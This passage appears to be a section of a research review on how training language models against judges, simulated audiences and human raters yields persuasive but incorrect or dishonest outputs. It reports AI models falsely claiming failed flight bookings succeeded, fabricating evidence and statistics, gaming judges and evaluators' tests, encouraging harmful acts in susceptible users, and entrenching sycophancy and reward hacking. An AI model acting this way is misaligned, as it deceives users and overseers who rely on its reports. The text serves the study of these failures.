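Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, ran a loop closer to the essay experiment. Seven models each wrote a complete data science project, including the code and a short paper, and revised it twice after receiving a grader's comments. Every model also served as a grader for every writer, including itself. Models gave their own final projects about nine percentage points more than the other six graders did, but this average hides large differences:

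| Writer | Average score from the six other graders | Own score minus that average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | −3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | −1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | +23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | +37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36% | +4 |

The two models that wrote best marked their own work down, while two of the weaker writers inflated their own scores the most. Some of this is general strictness or leniency, since the models that gave themselves high scores tended to give everyone high scores. The comparison also uses only graders at the end of the loop, so it doesn't show whether revision widened the gap.

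Alexander included a control that most studies of self-refinement lack, in which the writers had the same extra time but received no feedback. Writers other than Haiku averaged 78% with feedback and 74% without it. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from the extra time. Haiku gained far more from feedback, scoring 45% with it and 8% without, because graders told it that it had invented its data. But the graders missed a lot. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, only one of them, simulated data, lowered the scores substantially.

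### Training on the model's own verdicts

When a model is trained on a judge's verdicts, the mistakes the judge misses can change how the model later answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with small Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then judged whether each was right without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems.

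Zhou compared every final answer with the correct one from the dataset. The correct answers never appeared in a prompt or affected training. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

The same model generated and judged the answers, so the pass rate could have risen because training made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score the new answers. On a subset of 128 problems, this judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers Qwen3-4B gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. The wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. They were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge had accepted earlier, so the model hadn't simply learned to pad them.

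*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) suggests that a model's judging doesn't have to change when its writing does. Ordinary post-training made a family of models write more predictably but barely increased their preference for predictable writing as judges. The result needs some caution because every trained judge failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more creative, while the untrained judges passed.

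Zhou's most useful control kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers for being correct. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy didn't change. The convincing errors therefore came from the judge's reward, not from training on preferences by itself.

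This is an effect on persuasion, as defined earlier, because the false-positive rate rose but accuracy did not. The audience was a model, but experiments with human evaluators have found a similar effect from RLHF. The habit also appeared on problems outside the training set, and the model wrote these answers even without a judge. Zhou didn't test whether the habit would survive further training.

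### How large the gap can get

Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is the false-positive rate. The judge's pass rate is at + (1 − a)f. Before training, these values were about 0.21, 0.96 and 0.65, giving 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or 0.72. Subtracting the accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap:

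$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The upper limit is simple arithmetic, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of at most 80 points, and one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10. Zhou's experiments show how close training comes to this limit:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
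|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | Not reported |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the first two rows by making the models answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. They could otherwise solve most of the problems. When Qwen3-4B could reason, it got enough answers right that the judge had little room to accept more than were correct. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right. The large gap therefore comes from small models answering under these restrictions. It is most relevant to tasks where a model gets many answers wrong even without them.

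A small gap doesn't mean the judge is good at catching errors, however. In the run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept.

The effect also depends on how strict the judge is. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B, and training on Llama's verdicts had a weaker effect. Results also varied by chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and showed no inflation in the other two, although all five differed only in their random seeds.

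### Why more judges don't solve the problem

Bringing in a different judge would not fully solve the problem, because the tricks Qwen3-4B learned also fooled other models. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of its old wrong answers and 57% of its new ones. The share rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% even for Qwen3-14B, a much larger model.

When Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the run with the least inflation. If their errors had been independent, they would have accepted about 47%, the product of their individual acceptance rates (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Shared errors therefore account for only eight percentage points, and most of the failure comes from how often each judge accepts wrong answers on its own.

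Training against all three judges raised the share of wrong answers that they unanimously accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. If a wrong answer becomes plausible enough for every judge to accept it, no voting rule based only on their verdicts can reject it without also rejecting right answers that look the same.

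Panels of more capable judges share errors too. Researchers often summarise the overlap as an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

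The errors of stronger judges can overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time when choosing the better of two answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models were worth about 3.5, but they were right only 63% of the time, while the three strong judges' majority vote was right 93% of the time on the same comparisons. A panel can have a high effective number and still often be wrong, because the number measures how much independent evidence the panel provides.

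Both studies show how much judges' errors overlap on ordinary answers, but neither optimised a generator against its panel. Zhou's results suggest that the overlap can grow once a generator starts training on the judges' verdicts.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that changing the order of the judge's work was a much more effective remedy. Telling the judge to recompute the solution before scoring it, and to reject it if uncertain, left the false-positive rate at 71.9%. When the judge had to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the generator's answer in both cases. A Llama judge improved similarly, to a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

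The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of these problems when it worked independently, but when it scored an existing answer, it tended to agree with that answer. Zhou calls this anchoring. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, which shows that the generator's answer was influencing the judge, despite the instruction to recompute.

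The comparison may exaggerate the benefit in some of the later experiments. In those with Gemma, the judge that only scored answers could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems could reason for up to 2,048. Part of the improvement there may have come from the higher token limit.

The method also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the Qwen3-4B loop with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the check. But the generator's accuracy barely changed, so the new reward prevented convincing errors without teaching the model to solve more problems.

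Having a judge commit to its own solution before judging helps only if the judge can do the task. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one that a judge rated highest. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between the share it accepted and the share that passed real tests grew from 20 percentage points for a single program to 59 for the best of 16, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap for a Qwen3-8B judge from 38 points to 23, but raised it to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

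Having a judge commit to its own answer before reading the one it grades requires answers that can be compared exactly, such as numbers. A judge could write its own college essay before reading a student's, but the two wouldn't match even if both were excellent. Nobody has yet shown that this method works for the open-ended writing in which style and persuasion matter most.

### How a run-time habit becomes a trained one

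A run-time loop doesn't change the model's weights, but the system around the model may store the loop's results. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes a revision that affects one answer from a revised prompt that the system reuses for every later input. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge heavily favoured certain keywords, and the loop produced a prompt that added a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Developers can read such a prompt and delete the preamble, which they can't do with behaviour stored in weights.

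The habit enters the weights if developers use the revised outputs as training data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this to make a chatbot less harmful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggests an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and prompt it again to rewrite the reply. The new version warns that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers ran four such rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing each time from 16 written principles.

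They then trained a model on the original requests paired with the revised replies, leaving out the first drafts and the criticism. The new model therefore learned to give straight away the kind of reply that had previously taken a round of criticism. Any other preference that shaped the revisions would have passed into the weights in the same way. Reward models trained on human choices scored the replies as less harmful after each round of revision, but also less helpful. The criticism was often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally still less harmful than the first drafts.

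The clearest signs of extreme output appeared in the next stage, reinforcement learning against a reward model trained partly on a language model's choices. Overtrained models became too harsh with users who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to such questions. When the language model reasoned before choosing between two replies, it nearly always assigned one of them a probability close to 100%, and training on those probabilities produced more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

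The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why the limit helped. A label of 99% trains the reward model to score the preferred reply 4.6 points above the other, while a label of 60% trains it to score the preferred reply only 0.4 points higher. At an optimisation pressure of β = 1, the larger gap multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by 99 and the smaller one by 1.5. An overconfident judge therefore has much the same effect as stronger optimisation pressure.

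In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested more directly whether training on self-revised answers strengthens a bad habit. They first gave open models a fault. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Many of the resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. Each model then drafted replies to new prompts, reviewed and revised them, and was trained on the revisions. Sycophancy rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points. In models given a tendency to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, the same procedure reduced that tendency by roughly ten points.

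As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their first drafts, with no review. This also reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, but sycophancy fell by only 0.7. Self-review seems to have contributed to the rise in sycophancy, while much of the fall in reward hacking would have happened without it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because results varied widely between runs and the statistically significant difference they report from this control was for another method. They suggest that sycophancy persists through revision because it follows a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely between answers.

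Across the methods tested, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and hardly changed in the instruction-trained versions. Selecting answers with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy, so this kind of training can strengthen the habit even when a model doesn't judge its own work.

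## Experiments with simulated audiences

Training a generator on an audience's choices is a more direct test of whether these loops produce attention-seeking output than training it on a judge's marks. A judge of essays or maths answers is supposed to reward quality, whereas an audience only has to like a post, buy a product or vote for a candidate. Researchers usually simulate the audience by prompting a language model to play customers, voters or users. Training against such audiences generally makes messages more successful and often makes them less honest, but researchers have measured the loss of honesty less precisely than the best-known figures suggest.

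Researchers can use a simulated audience to train a model to manipulate without harming anyone. Some evidence supports this method. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects in survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. But nobody had optimised the material in those experiments to score well with GPT-4, and a critic that is accurate on ordinary outputs can become inaccurate on outputs optimised against it, as fixed reward models do.

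### The Moloch's Bargain experiment

El and Zou gave three tasks to two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, congressional candidates' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts meant to get likes. The prompt for each task included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

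GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas based on film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages about the same source, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most personas chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Text feedback adds the task of predicting what each of the 20 personas thought of the two messages. These thoughts may show which part of a message worked, which votes alone can't show. Both methods used a single pass through the training data.

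The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on the test sources. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate after rejection fine-tuning | Win rate after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
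| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

These gains are modest, and Qwen hardly improved at sales. El and Zou also tried GPT-4o-mini as the generator, so the same model wrote the messages and simulated the audience. It won 58.1% of sales contests after rejection fine-tuning, but after training with text feedback its social media posts were slightly less popular than before, winning 49.0% of contests. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election version of this experiment as unsafe.

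### Counting the harms

To look for side effects, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. They call these questions probes, and the wording matters because some are narrower than their names suggest:

- **Disinformation** means any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source. A false claim without a number doesn't count, while a true number from elsewhere does.
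- **Populism** means charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken".
- **Unsafe encouragement** means encouraging or glamorising harmful or illegal acts.
- **Misrepresentation** borrows its wording from US consumer law. Read literally, the question is whether the pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct, which isn't quite the same as whether the pitch is false.

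In one example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, but after text feedback, Qwen or Llama wrote that it had killed 80. In another, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone.

The table gives the share of messages that each probe flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

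| Probe | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| Populism (elections) | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
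| Disinformation (elections) | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

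The experiment is best known for finding a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. That figure describes Qwen, whose rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so the two models' rates were much closer after training than before.

The abstract also combines results from different models and methods:

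| Task | Gain in the abstract | Where the gain comes from | Harm in the abstract | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback |
| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, text feedback | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement | Qwen, text feedback |

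El and Zou's abstract for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference has the same figures. Mixing figures from different models doesn't always make the trade-off look worse. In elections, the Llama model with the 4.9-point gain had a 26.2% rise in disinformation, which is larger than the abstract's figure, and an 8.5% rise in populism, which is smaller. In sales, the model with the 6.3-point gain had only 5.7% more misrepresentation.

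A bigger problem is that the gains and harms are in different units. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate, while the harms are relative increases from rates that are often tiny. In percentage points, the win rate of Qwen's posts rose by 7.5 and their disinformation rate by 3.1. After text feedback, the win rate of Llama's sales pitches rose by 5.9 and their misrepresentation rate by 0.3. El and Zou's conclusion that the harms grew disproportionately depends largely on this choice of units.

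### How firm the result is

Most of the changes involve only a few messages. If we treat the messages before and after training as independent samples, only three of the 20 changes in the probe results exceed two standard errors: Qwen's two increases in disinformation on social media and Llama's decrease after text feedback. A comparison that matched messages about the same source might detect more. The overall pattern is stronger than most of the individual results because 18 of the 20 changes are increases. However, these changes aren't independent, since both methods share the same untrained model.

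El and Zou repeated the experiment with demographic profiles in place of film characters. GPT-4o-mini played audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Average win rates were higher than before in five of the six combinations of task and method, but harms increased less consistently, in 13 of 20 cases. Unsafe encouragement fell on average, and disinformation in elections didn't change. The larger gains didn't come with larger harms, which suggests that winning audiences and misleading them aren't tightly linked.

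This second experiment also shows how heavily the 188.6% figure depends on the untrained model's rate. After text feedback, Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media was 4.79% with both audiences. The untrained model's rate was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, so the relative increase was 189% in the first and 77% in the second. The untrained model had no contact with either audience, so the difference between the baselines presumably reflects chance or a different set of messages. When the linguistics blog Language Log discussed the work in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), one reader complained of "spurious precision", and the two baselines support that complaint.

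There is also a question of whether the audience's preferences caused the rise. Suppose a share p of messages contain an invented number, and such a message beats one without an invented number with probability w. Among the winners of two-way contests, the share with an invented number is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w$$

Even if invented numbers always won (w = 1), this share would be slightly less than 2p. A model that imitated the winners perfectly could therefore go from 1.66% to at most 3.3%, but Qwen reached 3.97% after rejection fine-tuning. The first baseline may have been low by chance, and a baseline of 2.70% would allow up to 5.3%. Or fine-tuning may have made Qwen less careful with its sources, whatever the audience preferred. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would separate these explanations, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones.

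The most consistent finding is that populist language increased for both models, with both methods and both audiences. Because populist language was already common before training, this result is based on far more messages than the results of the other probes. One model called its candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training and wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterwards. This small shift towards more extreme output fits the idea that audiences reward charged language.

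### What a simulated like leaves out

GPT-4o-mini had to choose one of two messages, whereas real users can ignore both, and customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. The experiment therefore measures relative appeal at first reading, not clicks, time spent or return visits. If people punish dishonesty later, training on their long-term behaviour could have quite different effects.

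The audience and the probes were related models from one company. Human evaluators checked the probes. In a small test, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of choices, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. They judged only which description made them more likely to buy, so the test supports the finding that training made the pitches more appealing but doesn't show that anyone was misled.

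El and Zou took the name Moloch from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off. They warn of a race to the bottom, but their models trained only once, on contests between their own messages. In a race, rivals would keep responding to each other over many rounds.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) simulate buyers and sellers haggling over goods such as rice and soap. Before training, the side that knew both parties' price limits often made misleading statements. In one exchange, a seller who would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. Even so, the less informed side usually got the better deal. Reinforcement learning on profit made the bargainers more effective and more dishonest. When buyer and seller trained together, sellers came out ahead instead of the two sides settling on a cooperative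 split, and the total gains from trade fell.

### Singling out susceptible users

Members of an audience can differ widely in ways that their average preference doesn't show. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to treat susceptible users differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like those ChatGPT collects from users. The training algorithm learns from single replies labelled good or bad. They repeated the training over several rounds, each time with new conversations from the latest model.

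The first experiments used simulated users whose ratings all rewarded bad behaviour. In one setting, the user asks for a flight booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking about the weather in New York. In another setting, users described a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. Almost all of the model's replies were appropriate at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users.

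Training on approval of harmful advice predictably produces harmful advice. The more informative experiment made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave sensible ratings. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users but still gave the others appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model can use other cues that predict approval.

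Making susceptible users rarer offers little protection here. With a fixed critic, the best reply to each prompt doesn't depend on how common that prompt is, and the prompt includes a description of the user. Rarity only leaves fewer examples from which to learn the best reply to susceptible users, and Llama learned it even when they made up just 2% of users.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users were susceptible, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and models trained with 2% susceptible users, and often showed little change even when all the users in training were susceptible. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines how to measure manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

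The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried could also mislead developers. When up to three-quarters of the training data came from standard safety datasets, the harmful behaviour barely decreased, but scores on the public tests improved. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying about success but discouraged users from booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

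The susceptible users were simulated by Llama-3-8B itself, or by GPT-4o-mini in one setting, with prompts that led them to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward such replies, or whether they would reveal their susceptibility as clearly as the written descriptions did. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of people are susceptible. They seem right about the incentive, but a model with real users would still have to identify the susceptible ones from much weaker cues.

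### Longer training against a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models for longer and used a clearer test of honesty. Their setting is criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court. A small Qwen model acts as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger Qwen model acts as juror and outputs a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward is almost entirely the change in that probability. Any evidence the prosecutor cites that isn't on the list counts as a fabrication.

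With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smaller prosecutor initially raised the probability by 49 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. They also increased in two settings outside the training data, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The effect is much larger than in Moloch's Bargain, and the baseline is high enough that relative and absolute changes give the same impression.

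The juror's resistance seems to have made the prosecutor more likely to fabricate. The prosecutor made at least one false claim in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication.

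Some of what the prosecutor learned may work only on a language model. It began to write phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", and this kind of pressure was among the tactics most strongly associated with success. A human juror would probably find the phrase odd, but the model juror had been instructed to report its belief as a number and may have treated the phrase as a request to change that number.

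The prosecutor could also fabricate claims without recognising them as false. Wei and colleagues extracted fabricated claims and asked the prosecutor whether each was true of the case. Later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. Extra training made the prosecutor almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but it used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before, since the reward still favoured them.

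Subtracting points for each such tactic worked better, cutting the number per trial by more than half. But persuasion also improved much less. For the smaller prosecutor, changes in belief grew by about 27%, compared with about 75% without the penalty. Starting from honest speeches by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved the trade-off. But the same model played the juror, supplied the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards, so the prosecutor may partly have learned to use tactics that this model doesn't recognise.

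The trial data came from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), a paper on making simulated decision-makers behave more like people. Better simulations would make experiments like these more informative about real audiences. They would also make it more likely that a model trained to manipulate a simulated audience could manipulate a real one. The paper warns that similar techniques could help people exploit vulnerable decision-makers.

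## Experiments with human participants

A message that persuades a simulated juror may not persuade a real one, so researchers have to test the claim about persuasion on people. They have tested whether training a model for approval makes it better at convincing people of wrong answers. The main study found a large effect, but in half of that study the critic had no way to check the answers it scored. Researchers have also measured how much more persuasive a model becomes when a critic picks its replies for persuasiveness. The gain so far is a few points on a 100-point scale, from a method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

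### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a version of Llama-2-7B answered reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. In the second, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve difficult problems from the APPS dataset.

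For the reading task, the critic was one of two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. The programming critic was a rule that rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, whereas a program had to pass all the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem, to count as correct. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, not far below the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

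Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved of their answers more often:

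| Task and critic | Change in approval | People's error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, critic trained on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, critic trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rises in the false-positive rate as 24.1% and 18.3%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is between wrong answers to the same questions.

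The other two columns show which answers received the extra approval. Approval counts the right and wrong answers people accepted, while the error rate counts the right answers they rejected and the wrong answers they accepted. If accuracy didn't change, half the sum of the two increases is the rise in accepted wrong answers, as a share of all answers. For programming, this rise is 14.35 points, the whole gain in approval. For the general critic, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. For the critic trained on similar arguments, accepted wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while accepted right answers fell by 4.8. A developer who tracked only human approval would have thought all three models had improved.

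The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and critic, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers and tested them on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed critics. Zhou's similar control, with a model as judge, gave the same result. In the reading task, the smaller rise is partly to be expected, because a reward that depends only on the chosen answer does not train the generator to argue well. Evaluators found its arguments unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure.

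### More convincing mistakes

One reading question asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. The original version gave a loose argument about savings and subscriptions. The trained version added quotations with figures for the value open access would bring to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated, but the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

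The original model also fabricated evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments were less consistent. In one case it switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Training made the arguments more coherent but did not make the answers more accurate.

Training made the model's programs better at passing the tests written by its critics, the human evaluators, even when the programs were wrong. One incorrect program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test. After training, incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. This made them harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

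This is persuasion in the sense defined earlier, and it may be hard to detect from the model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried to do so with a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations. An earlier version of the method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

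### The critic that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the reward model received the question, the two options, and the generator's answer and argument, but not the passage, so it could score arguments for plausibility but not check them against the story.

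The generator also received little of the story. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. Without that information, a generator mostly has to guess, and it can raise its reward mainly by arguing better for its guess. When Chandna's team reran the original setup, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

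They then fixed the setup for the critic trained on general preferences. They gave both the generator and the critic the full passage. They replaced Llama 2, which can't read such long texts, with Llama-3.1-8B, and had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. The critic's new instructions also distinguished quotations that matched the story from those that didn't. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The critic's score also rose, so the generator was now earning more reward by getting more answers right.

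The missing passages may not be the whole explanation, though. In another run, Chandna and colleagues shortened the generator's passages and hid them from the critic again, but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference. They didn't have the computing budget to find out which, because each full-length run took eight high-end processors about three days.

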